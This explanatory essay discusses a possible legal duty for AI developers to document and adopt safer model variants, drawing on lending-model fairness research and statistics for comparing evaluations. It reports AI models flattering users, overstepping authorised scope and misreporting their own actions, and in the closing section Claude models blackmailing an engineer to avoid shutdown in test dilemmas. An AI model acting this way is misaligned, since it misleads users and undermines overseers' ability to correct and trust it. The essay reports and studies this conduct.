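# The Duty to Document and Adopt Safer Alternatives Found During AI Model Development

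## What a safer alternative is and what a duty could require

The duty to document and adopt safer alternatives is a possible legal obligation on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models. While building a model, a developer trains many versions and tries many safeguards, then releases only some of them. A version or safeguard it left out may have looked safer in testing than what it released. A mild form of the duty would require the developer to record the alternatives and its reasons for leaving them out, while a strong form would require it to use the safer alternative.

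A *variant* is any version of a model that a developer has trained or configured and could release. A *mitigation* is a measure that lowers a model's risk, such as extra training, a filter or a usage limit. A *set-aside alternative* is a variant or mitigation that a developer tested but did not adopt, even though it looked safer in some respect. It may be worse in other respects. For example, a variant that flatters its users less may also be worse at mathematics. An untested idea that an engineer raised in a meeting is not a set-aside alternative, though the developer may still deserve criticism for not trying it.

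### How developers build a language model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models. Developers build these models in stages, each starting from the result of the one before, and rarely publish the intermediate steps. The Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published these steps for a family of six models, and its report, *K2-Horizon* (2026), describes the order of the work.

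Pretraining takes most of the computing power. The model receives web pages, code, scientific papers and other text, and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. The largest K2-Horizon model processed 15.1 trillion tokens in this stage. A run of that size is too expensive to repeat, so the team used small experiments and forecasts to settle the main choices beforehand, including the mix of text. A further stage followed, using about 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material.

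Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The K2-Horizon team used reinforcement learning to train five specialists, for tasks such as search and scientific reasoning, then merged them into one model and fine-tuned it to address gaps found in testing. All this took 13.3 days for the largest model, short enough for a developer to try more than one training method. For two of its smaller models, the team found that a coding specialist was better if it started from a version already trained on mathematics, and dropped the other starting point.

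Developers add further safeguards to the finished model. They write a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. They also use filters to block dangerous requests or replies, and they continue to monitor the model after release. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes how developers combine safeguards across training, deployment and later monitoring so that the failure of any one does less damage. Developers test the model throughout development and again before release.

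Alternatives turn up at each of these points. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, and the K2-Horizon release includes 380. Most checkpoints could never serve as a product. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 780 checkpoints for social bias and found that early ones often failed to give any valid answer to a test question. Late checkpoints are more realistic candidates, as are models trained with different reward mixes, meaning different weights on the scores that guide reinforcement learning. Filters offer finer choices. A filter typically gives each request a risk score and blocks those above a threshold, so a lower threshold stops more misuse but also turns away more harmless questions. A system prompt is even easier to change because it needs no training.

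A developer can also delay a release. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in its coming model Astra. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI released the model on 3 September with stronger protections against harmful cyber actions, as its *Safety overview* (2026) describes. For an update to an existing product, a developer can also keep the old version.

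### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI passed over that last option in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because the new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed what they told it, including their doubts and anger. The main sources are two OpenAI posts, the brief *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the much fuller *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

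For each update, OpenAI's teams tested many small changes to post-training separately, then combined them in one model and evaluated the result. The April update combined changes to the use of feedback, to memory and to the freshness of the data. One change was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer, so a model trained on their ratings can learn to agree with them. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

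Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for their New York Times article, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. They reported that engineers made many candidates for the update and narrowed them to the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then ran A/B tests, which give different versions to different users and compare the results. Users preferred the responses of one candidate, known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

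Automated evaluations of the model's behaviour also generally looked good. The safety evaluations that could stop a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, and OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (false statements that a model presents as fact) and deception more to track progress than to block a release. No launch test measured sycophancy, although the rival developer Anthropic had built one in 2022. However, some of the expert testers who spend time with each new model before launch indicated that this one "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed that impression against the favourable results and launched because of the positive signals from users.

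OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took around 24 hours. OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or personality, block a launch even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) welcomed the detail of OpenAI's account but considered the company's biggest mistake to be letting automated tests and A/B results overrule the testers.

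The launch of HH is not a clear-cut example of a set-aside alternative. The older version was safer and already in use, so it was clearly practical, but OpenAI had only an impression that HH flattered users more, not a measurement. A rule limited to measured differences would miss this case, while extending it to every tester's misgiving might cover a great many launches. OpenAI also had no test for flattery, so it could not have known whether another finalist flattered users less than HH did.

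The decision about what to restore is more awkward for the company. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the previous version, GG, from late March, was also too sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, publicly acknowledged that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI could have restored an older version, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Nobody had yet measured how much better an older version would have been. Even so, OpenAI appears to have kept a model with a fault it had acknowledged because the model was more capable, which is closer to the problem an adoption rule would address than the original launch was.

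A later case had the measurements that were missing in 2025. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within the scope the user had authorised and how it reported its own actions. It had improved on laziness, the tendency to stop when a task becomes difficult, but this time OpenAI gave up the improvement. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding laziness (quoted in Pearl,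 2026, *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*).

### Four separate duties

A law could ask four different things of a developer in OpenAI's position, and much confusion comes from running them together.

A *search duty* would require the developer to look for safer alternatives, which means both making different versions of a model and measuring their safety. By April 2025 OpenAI had made many versions of GPT-4o, so a search duty would have changed little unless it required OpenAI to test those versions for sycophancy.

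A *record duty* would require the developer to write down what it tried, how each option performed and why it chose as it did. Some developers already keep such notes for engineering purposes. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026), a technical report on a model for Indian languages, includes a table that marks each fine-tuning run as retained, discarded or selected. The team discarded one run because of a problem with how it had split data points, and restarted another from an earlier checkpoint because the later ones showed signs of a technical fault. Neither reason concerned safety, but the same format could hold safety results. Impressions are harder to record in a table, and in the GPT-4o case the only warning was an impression.

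Under a *disclosure duty*, the developer would have to show the record to others, such as a regulator, a court, an outside auditor or the public. Developers already publish system cards, which are reports on a model's testing, risks and safeguards, but OpenAI said it produced these for big new launches. OpenAI published its long account of the April update only after the failure. Three months later, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), by four former US government technology officials, still listed as open questions who had authorised the release, how the update had scored against earlier models, and what internal reports of sycophancy existed.

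An *adoption duty* would require the developer to use the safer alternative, either always or unless it had a good enough reason not to. For GPT-4o, the dispute would have been over whether better mathematics, science and coding justified keeping GG in service. US law already has similar rules in other fields. If an employer's neutral practice disproportionately harms a protected group, even unintentionally (a "disparate impact"), the employer can be liable for refusing to adopt a less harmful practice that serves the same legitimate purpose. In product liability, many courts treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the product's foreseeable risks at acceptable cost.

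A legislature could require developers to document safer alternatives without requiring them to adopt any. A duty to adopt without a duty to document would be hard to enforce, because outsiders would seldom learn that a safer alternative had existed.

### Knowledge, blame and hindsight

People usually judge fault by what someone knew and what they could have done about it. When a developer tests a safer alternative and sets it aside, the test results indicate that it knew of a risk, and the working variant indicates that it could have reduced that risk. Suppose two companies release equally harmful chatbots. One never tried anything else, while the other built a less harmful version and shelved it because users spent less time with it. Most people would blame the second company more, because it chose to release the more harmful version, while the first may only have been careless. Gretchen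 Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, made a similar distinction when she told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that some harm from chatbots designed to keep people engaged "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen."

The argument has limits. A company that should have looked for a safer alternative and didn't may be just as much at fault as one that knew of one, and a law that punished only companies that knew would give developers a reason not to look. It also matters why a company shelved a safer variant. Shelving it because it gave dangerous medical advice is very different from shelving it because it was less popular.

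It can also be hard to establish what a developer knew. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. The two accounts may be compatible, since a conversation among colleagues is not a formal test finding. But the difference matters for blame, because discussing the exact fault shows much more knowledge than a vague sense that something is off.

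Hindsight bias complicates the matter further, because people who know how a decision turned out tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was. OpenAI wrote that, "looking back", the testers' assessments had been "hinting at something important". On the day of the launch, OpenAI also had favourable evaluations and contented users to weigh against those hints. Testers may have had similar doubts about earlier updates that caused no trouble, and nobody has a reason to go back and count those cases.

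The number of variants makes this worse. Yahia and colleagues compared ten versions of one model that differed only in their random seed, the arbitrary number that fixes the chance elements of training. On one test of stereotyping, the versions' overall scores lay within 4 percentage points of each other, but their scores for bias about physical appearance differed by as much as 19. The seed closest to neutral on this test was not the closest on another. After a complaint about physical appearance, a critic could point to a version with a much better score, although the developer would have had no good reason to prefer that version beforehand. With enough checkpoints and enough kinds of harm, somebody can nearly always find a variant that did better on the one harm that occurred. A record from before the launch would help a court allow for this by showing which differences the developer had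 seen at the time and on which other measures the same variant had done worse.

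## Searching for a better model: what hiring and lending show

The search for safer alternatives is easiest to study in models much simpler than chatbots, such as those that score job applicants and borrowers. Disparate impact law has long given US employers and lenders a reason to look for less harmful models. Researchers call a model that does the same job with less disparate impact a *less discriminatory algorithm*. Most of what they know about finding one comes from lending. Financial regulators inspect lenders routinely, whereas the federal employment regulator mostly waits for complaints, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 35 interviews with engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors.

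### Equally accurate models that pick different people

Suppose an employer uses a model to choose among ten men and ten women, and six of each would do the job well. Two candidate models make these choices:

| | Model A, men | Model A, women | Model B, men | Model B, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants selected | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Unsuitable applicants selected | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
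| Share of all applicants selected | 80% | 40% | 60% | 60% |

Each model makes four mistakes on twenty people, selecting two unsuitable people and missing two suitable ones, so both are 80% accurate. But A selects men at twice the rate of women, while B selects both at the same rate. The employer gains nothing by using A.

*Model multiplicity* is the existence of many models that are about equally accurate but treat people differently. It arises because the same number of mistakes can fall on different people. Four mistakes can fall on twenty people in 4,845 ways, although most of these combinations match no model that anyone could sensibly train. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, count two models as equivalent if their performance on a test set differs by less than a threshold that suits the context.

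If a larger share of one group than another would succeed, a perfect predictor has to select the two groups at different rates. In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) worked out how accurate a model must be before this forces a trade-off between accuracy and equal selection rates. If 60% of one group of borrowers and 40% of an equally large group would repay, and wrongly approving a borrower costs the lender as much as wrongly rejecting one, their formula puts the limit at 90% accuracy. For any less accurate model, some set of decisions is at least as accurate and approves both groups at the same rate. But the formula assumes that somebody already knows who will repay, so a developer may not be able to train a model to make those decisions.

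### How a search works

The developer first sets a tolerance, which is how much accuracy an alternative may lose and still count. It also divides its data into three parts, one for training the candidate models, one for comparing them and one for checking the model it selects.

The developer then trains many candidate models. It can add or remove input features, fill gaps in the data differently, change the random seed or try another family of models. It can also change the training objective to penalise disparity as well as mistakes. It can move the cut-off score without retraining, but a stricter cut-off typically widens the gaps between groups, and a looser one lets more bad loans through. Finally, the developer plots each candidate's accuracy against its disparity, drops the candidates outside the tolerance and picks the remaining one with the least disparity.

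*Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) compared accuracy and disparity across about four million small models that predicted income, employment or mortgage outcomes. It measured disparity as the gap in selection rates between white people and everyone else. Among models of the same type trained on the same dataset, that gap often varied by about 20 percentage points, while accuracy usually varied by less than five. Choosing the model with the smallest gap therefore reduced accuracy only slightly in most cases. The main exception was one type of model on the mortgage data, where that choice might have reduced accuracy by about five points.

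Lenders' own searches are usually much narrower. Most of the people Black and colleagues interviewed about their searches relied on "drop-one" analysis, which removes one input feature at a time and retrains the model. One engineer called drop-one an old-school method that no longer works, and many others agreed that complex models need something better. A few described training thousands of candidate models and choosing the fairest of those that performed within 1–2% of the best. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) proposes comparing whole families of models, with mortgage lending as its test case.

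Legal caution explains much of this narrowness. Many lenders fear that using data on race while building a model would count as intentional discrimination, so they keep such data from the people who build it. Some builders learn that they must change the model without learning what was wrong with it. One lender gave its builders an automatic bias check but capped the number of runs, because enough runs could let them infer the demographic data.

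### The argument for a duty to search

The full version of *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Black, Koepke, Kim, Barocas and Hsu, 2024) argues that the law should require companies to search for less discriminatory models. Their argument starts from multiplicity. If a model has a disparate impact, an equally accurate model with less of it almost always exists, but developers are unlikely to find it if they look only at accuracy. So it makes little sense to call the disparity necessary when a reasonable effort would have reduced it.

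The developer is also the right party to search for a better model. It has the data and computing power, and it already trains and compares many candidate models to improve accuracy, so measuring disparity as well adds little work. A rejected applicant has none of these advantages, so if the applicant had to produce a better model, success would depend mostly on how much money they had.

The paper proposes two legal routes. A court could require a company that defends a model with a disparate impact to show that it made a reasonable search for less discriminatory alternatives before using the model. Separately, new regulations could require companies to search for such alternatives and adopt them. The proposal covers employment, housing and credit. No court had ruled on such a duty when the paper was written.

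The claim that a less discriminatory alternative "almost always exists" is weak because it is true even if the alternative reduces the disparity only slightly. Black and colleagues accept that nobody can promise a large reduction, that a developer can't know beforehand which changes will help, and that some searches would cost more than a company can bear. In response, they cite Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to approve loans. An independent monitor found models for Upstart with less disparate impact and comparable performance, without exploring every stage of development. This is good evidence that a modest search can succeed, but it comes from only one company.

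### Proving that no better model exists

If an ordinary search finds no alternative, that is weak evidence that none exists, since the developer may not have looked hard enough. *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending* (Gillis, Meursault and Ustun, 2024) presents a method that can either find an alternative or prove that none of a certain kind exists. It covers linear models, which give each fact about an applicant a weight, add up the weights and approve anyone whose total is above a cut-off.

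A lender can make two kinds of mistake. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of people who would repay but whom the model rejects. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of people who would default but whom it approves. If f₀ is the lender's model and f an alternative, the method solves this problem:

minimise the gap between groups under f, subject to FNR(f) ≤ FNR(f₀) + ε and FPR(f) ≤ FPR(f₀) + ε

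Here ε is the tolerance, zero by default. Limiting both rates is stricter than limiting overall accuracy, because it stops an alternative from offsetting extra bad loans by rejecting fewer good customers.

The solver searches all linear models by splitting the possibilities into branches and discarding any branch that can't beat the best model found so far. It tracks the smallest gap it has found and a lower bound on the gap of any linear model. When the two are equal, this proves that no linear model has a smaller gap on that data. Most methods for training fair models use approximations that are faster to compute, so they can miss an alternative and can't prove that none exists.

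Gillis and colleagues ran 18 audits using three public datasets: 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO, 1,000 German credit records and 32,561 income records. They trained two types of baseline model on each dataset, then tested them under normal conditions, under stricter lending and with fewer people repaying. They measured the gap in false negative rates between men and women in the German and income data, and between people with short and long credit histories in the FICO data. Lenders use the length of a credit history as a stand-in for a legally protected distinction.

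The method found a model with a smaller gap in all 18 audits, and in 14 of them it proved within an hour that no linear model could do better. With a linear baseline under normal conditions, the gap on the FICO data fell from 13.9% to 3.3%. These proofs hold only for linear models, the chosen measure of disparity and the features in the dataset, so a different kind of model or a new feature might still do better.

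### Gains that vanish on new data

Those results come from the same data that the method searched. Gillis and colleagues also tried each alternative on people it had not seen, and the gap still shrank in 15 of the 18 audits. The error rates held up less well. These are the results for linear baselines under normal conditions:

| Dataset | Gap on the searched data | Gap on new data | False positive rate on new data |
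|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | 13.9% → 3.3% | 10.2% → 2.3% | 11.6% → 12.6% |
| German credit | 12.3% → 0.0% | 6.9% → 4.7% | 34.4% → 62.3% |
| Income | 0.9% → 0.0% | 4.7% → 4.3% | 1.2% → 1.1% |

The FICO alternative looks like a real improvement with a small drawback, but the German one does not. It approved nearly twice the share of people who would default as the baseline did, and no lender would call that equally good. The German search had only about 200 people and 56 features, so it could easily fit chance patterns in the sample. Across all 18 audits, only two alternatives kept both error rates on new data at or below the baseline's. Both were on the income data, and they narrowed the gap by 0.4 and 1.1 points. A third qualifies under the half-point tolerance that the researchers allowed for non-linear baselines.

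Laufer and colleagues showed that this problem is worse in court, where both sides have already seen all the data. A plaintiff could present a rule that approves exactly those people in the old data who repaid, and everyone in the new data. The rule would be perfectly accurate on the old data and perfectly equal on the new data, but useless for future applicants. The researchers conclude that numbers alone can't define a less discriminatory algorithm. Under their definition, people must be able to *reasonably project* that the alternative will be at least as accurate and significantly less unequal. To decide whether a company did wrong, they would use only the data it had during development, since two models that looked identical then may perform differently on later data.

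They also tested a simple search. For each setting, they trained 10,000 models, sampled up to 100 at random, picked the one with the least disparity on one set of data, and checked it on another. On a large income dataset, the search cut the gap in selection rates by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points compared with the average candidate, and accuracy improved slightly with one type of model. On the German credit data, they found no significant reduction in the gap.

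Laufer and colleagues also found that even when the search worked, the model it picked was often not the best of the 100 on new data. On the income data, it was the best between 30% and 73% of the time, depending on the type of model. On the German data, it was the best less than 2% of the time, compared with 1% for picking at random. So a developer that searches in good faith will often reject a model that later turns out to be less discriminatory. They warn against punishing companies for this, but their warning does not cover a company that saw a clear and repeatable difference and ignored it.

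### When a search may stop

Critics of a search duty point out that a developer can always train one more model. One financial services blog, quoted by Hays and colleagues, complained that "no constraints or limits on this search have been proposed". Laufer and colleagues proved that finding the least discriminatory model is computationally intractable in general, but they also showed that a developer with full information about the population could get very close to it efficiently. A law that required only significant improvements would avoid most of the difficulty.

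Hays and colleagues offer a stopping rule. The developer decides what one more model costs and what a given reduction in disparity is worth, and stops when the expected benefit of another model falls below its cost. It can't know that benefit exactly, but it can calculate a ceiling. After t models, with a chance δ of being wrong, the probability that the next model beats the best so far is at most

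1 − ((t − 1)/δ + 1)^(−1/(t − 1))

With δ at 5%, that comes to about 11% after 60 models and 1% after 1,000. If the best model so far has a gap of 10 percentage points, the next one can narrow it by at most 10 points, so the expected gain is at most about 1.1 points after 60 models and 0.1 after 1,000. A developer could show a court this calculation as evidence that it had searched enough.

The meaningful gains in their experiments ended much sooner. After about 60 models, each new one improved the result by only hundredths of a percent. Training cost about $0.00004 per model, so expense did not justify stopping early. However, these models learned from samples of 3,000 people. Real lenders may have millions of records, which makes each model more expensive to train and probably makes the models more alike. The rule also covers only repeats of one training procedure, so a lender could train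 many nearly identical models without trying a feature that would have helped.

A regulator checking the lender's work also sees only a sample. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out a statistical test of whether a less discriminatory alternative exists, given limited data. A further complication, which the title calls "selective labels," is that a lender only learns whether people repay if it lends to them.

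### How much accuracy to give up

The number of alternatives that qualify depends on how much extra cost is tolerated, and US authorities never settled that limit. In 2020 the Department of Housing and Urban Development said that companies need not accept "materially greater costs". In 2023 it said that an alternative would not fail merely because it cost somewhat more.

Regulators gave no figure for how much performance loss lenders should accept, so lenders set their own. A former regulator told Black and colleagues that several companies were "0 change", meaning they would accept no loss of performance. Another interviewee described model builders who refused an alternative that scored 0.49 on a measure of how well a model separates good borrowers from bad, when their baseline scored 0.5. Executives usually made the final decision, and one engineer explained that they could decide an alternative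 was not worth the cost and accept the legal risk.

Some interviewees pointed out that the same companies let a model's performance slip by 2.5% or 5% before they retrain it. They asked why a loss of that size is acceptable there but not when accepting it would reduce discrimination. The comparison isn't quite fair, since putting off a repair is different from choosing a worse model, but it does undermine the claim that a tiny difference in performance is a business necessity. Refusing to accept any loss also treats differences that are probably noise as if they were real.

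### The credit regulator changes course

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes Regulation B, the main rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the rule had recognised an "effects test", another name for disparate impact. By 2023 the bureau was calling on lenders to search for less discriminatory models themselves. A lawyer at one lender told Black and colleagues that regulators expected the company to search and to document its searches, and that the company did so more to avoid an unpleasant inspection than a lawsuit.

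The bureau then reversed its position. It first announced in a memo that it would no longer pursue bias cases based only on statistics. In April 2025 an executive order directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their rules and enforcement. The bureau proposed a new Regulation B that November and published the final version on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. In the new text, the bureau states that the Act does not provide for the effects test. A lender can still violate the rule by deliberately using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed.

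The bureau argued mainly that the Act, unlike some other anti-discrimination laws, has no language that provides for disparate impact, as the law firm WBK reports in *CFPB Adopts Final Amendments to ECOA Regulations*. It considered bringing the rule into line with the statute more important than people's reliance on the old reading.

The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, replied in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that Congress modelled the Act on employment law as the Supreme Court had interpreted it in 1971, when the court accepted disparate impact claims. Congress has since amended the Act several times without removing such claims, and regulators of both parties accepted them for 50 years. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down.

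The courts may not follow the bureau, since they interpret statutes for themselves. Disparate impact claims also remain available under the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages, and under the laws of several states. But a lender that makes car loans or issues credit cards has lost much of its federal reason to search. The dispute is about what Congress wrote, so it doesn't show whether searching works, but it does show how fragile the practice was. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that, without the legal risk, the lender would not review its models for discrimination at all. They finished their interviews before the final rule, so they could not find out whether lenders have stopped.

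### What carries over to language models

The biggest difference from language models is cost. Hays and colleagues trained four million models for about $165, while K2-Horizon's developers could not afford to repeat even one full pretraining run, so no law could sensibly require a developer to pretrain 60 language models and release the safest.

Later choices, such as checkpoints, filters and system prompts, take much less compute to compare than earlier ones, and post-training choices fall in between. A filter's threshold works much like a lender's cut-off score. The developer can try many settings, plot the misuse each one stops against the harmless requests it blocks, and choose one.

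Some of the mathematics also applies to AI models. Hays and colleagues suggest using their stopping rule when a developer picks the best of many randomly generated prompts. The rule would not work for checkpoints from a single training run, because it assumes independent candidates and each checkpoint is trained from the one before. The proofs of Gillis and colleagues have no practical equivalent for large language models. Their solver sometimes ran out of time on linear models with 147 features, and a large language model has billions of adjustable numbers. A developer could show that it had searched reasonably, but not that no safer model existed.

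Measurement is also harder. A lender can compare models by two or three numbers, but a chatbot can flatter, deceive or help with a crime. Each of these needs its own test, such as the sycophancy test that OpenAI lacked in April 2025, so much of the cost of searching for a better language model comes from testing. Small or noisy tests also raise the problem that Laufer and colleagues found, because the checkpoint that looks safest may have scored well by chance, and the developer may have rejected a safer one.

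AI developers would probably have the same arguments as lenders about how much performance loss to tolerate. A developer that waits until it has seen the results to decide how much capability it will give up can always conclude that the safer version loses too much. If it sets the limit beforehand, as a careful lender does, outsiders can at least check whether it stayed within it.

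## Judging whether a variant is safer and what it costs

Developers estimate a language model's harms mostly from tests. They give each variant a set of prompts, and people or another model grade the replies. A variant can score better because it is safer, because of chance, or because its training data included similar prompts. It may also have become worse at something the test does not cover.

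### How to run a comparison

The developer starts by specifying the harm. "Harmful replies" is too vague, because a grader needs to know whether bad medical advice counts the same as an insult. The developer then preregisters the evaluation, which means writing down the tests, the number of prompts, the grading rules and the smallest difference that would matter before seeing any results.

*Best Practice* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (nine countries and the European Union), recommends that evaluators preregister their tests, adjust settings on one set of questions and report results from another, and record which settings they discarded and why. The guidance mainly covers capability tests and leaves out tests of refusals and of how a model tends to behave, but the same practices suit those too. NIST's *Towards Best Practices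 for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces a similar, voluntary US draft.

Both variants should answer the same prompts under the same settings, and the same grader should mark the answers. The prompts shouldn't have been collected by attacking only one of the variants. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 small models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. The jailbreaks that worked best on one model worked less well on models from other pretraining runs, even when the training data was the same. A new model can therefore look safer than an old one because the testers collected their prompts by attacking the old one. The problem nearly disappeared when two models shared a pretraining run, as variants from the same post-training effort usually do.

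### A worked example

Suppose a developer tests two variants on 2,000 prompts that invite harmful replies. Variant A gives 24 harmful replies (1.2%) and variant B gives 8 (0.4%), a difference of 0.8 percentage points.

The standard error measures how much that difference would typically vary by chance:

√(0.012 × 0.988 / 2,000 + 0.004 × 0.996 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0028, or 0.28 percentage points

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from about 0.25 to 1.35 points. B is probably safer on prompts like these, but the improvement could be small. If the two variants were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 0.45% of the time (a p-value of 0.0045). Researchers usually accept a result with a p-value below 0.05, so B easily meets that threshold if this was the only comparison the developer planned.

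This calculation does not account for the fact that both variants answered the same prompts. A paired test does, by counting only the prompts where exactly one variant failed. If six of B's eight failures were on prompts that A also failed, A alone failed on 18 prompts and B alone on 2, and the p-value drops to about 0.0004. If the variants never failed on the same prompt, it is about 0.007. The developer should therefore keep the result for every prompt as well as the totals.

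In real tests, many prompts are rewordings of one another, and ten versions of one question give a developer less information than ten different questions. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small. If that were true here, the correct interval would include zero. A developer can check for this problem by testing a model against itself. If the method often finds a difference, its error bars are too narrow.

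### The best of twenty

Now suppose the developer made twenty variants, compared each with A, and picked B because it had the best score. Even if none of the twenty was safer than A, the best-scoring one could easily look safer by chance. With twenty independent comparisons and a threshold of 0.05, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The Bonferroni correction accounts for this by dividing the threshold by the number of comparisons. Here that gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, so B's p-value of 0.0045 no longer passes.

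*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. In 19% of the simulations, at least one of the six comparisons wrongly showed a difference. A Bonferroni correction reduced this to 4%. With six real models and 1,497 questions, five of the fifteen pairs seemed to differ, and three still did after correction. *evalci* (2026) points out that the correction has to count every comparison the developer made, including unreported ones.

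However, the Bonferroni threshold can be too strict, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same prompts. Testing twenty similar variants therefore gives fewer than twenty independent chances of a lucky result. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) used the example of the 27 variants of Llama 4 that Meta tested privately before one release. They calculated that 27 related variants count as between 5 and 19 unrelated ones, depending on how similar they are. B would pass if its twenty rivals counted as ten unrelated variants.

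Missing the stricter threshold doesn't show that A and B are equally safe. B is still the better choice if it has no added drawbacks. The sensible next step is to retest A and B on new prompts. Because this is a single planned comparison, the 0.05 threshold applies again. With 2,000 new prompts, a true difference of 0.8 points would meet that threshold about four times in five.

The true difference is probably smaller, though, because the developer picked B for its good score. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen et al., 2026) measured this effect on capability leaderboards by ranking models on half of the tasks and scoring them again on the other half. The top model's first score was off by an average of 2.4 percentage points. If B's real advantage is only 0.4 points, the developer would need nearly 10,000 prompts for the same chance of confirming it. That may be expensive, but a developer that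 saw B's result and never retested it has a weak case for later dismissing it as noise.

### Luck in training

Chance in training also affects how safe a model turns out to be. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two small models on harmless data, repeating each run with five random seeds. They tested 150 saved checkpoints on 440 unsafe instructions. In the most extreme case, the same recipe produced a model that complied with 73% of the instructions under one seed and 82% under another. Some of that gap came from the test, since scores also varied when they tested one model repeatedly. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a test with one reply per prompt misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, so a careful developer collects several replies to each.

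How much the seed matters depends on whether the developer wants to use B itself or B's training method. If it could release B, it only needs to know that B is safer, even if a lucky seed is the reason. Before using the method on its next model, it has to repeat the method with several seeds, because a seed that was lucky for B won't make the next model safer. A critic who says that a developer ignored a safer method should have to show evidence beyond a single good checkpoint.

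### Safer on the test only

A large and repeatable improvement can still be misleading if the variant was trained on something close to the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. Anthropic had found that its Claude models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, in different ways and measured how often each misbehaved, averaged across three tests in which it could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

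| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with better reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| A larger set of these | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

In the first three kinds of training data, the AI itself faced the dilemma, much as in the tests. In the advice data, a user faced the dilemma and the AI helped them think it through. This data resembled the tests much less, yet it worked as well as a test-like dataset 28 times its size.

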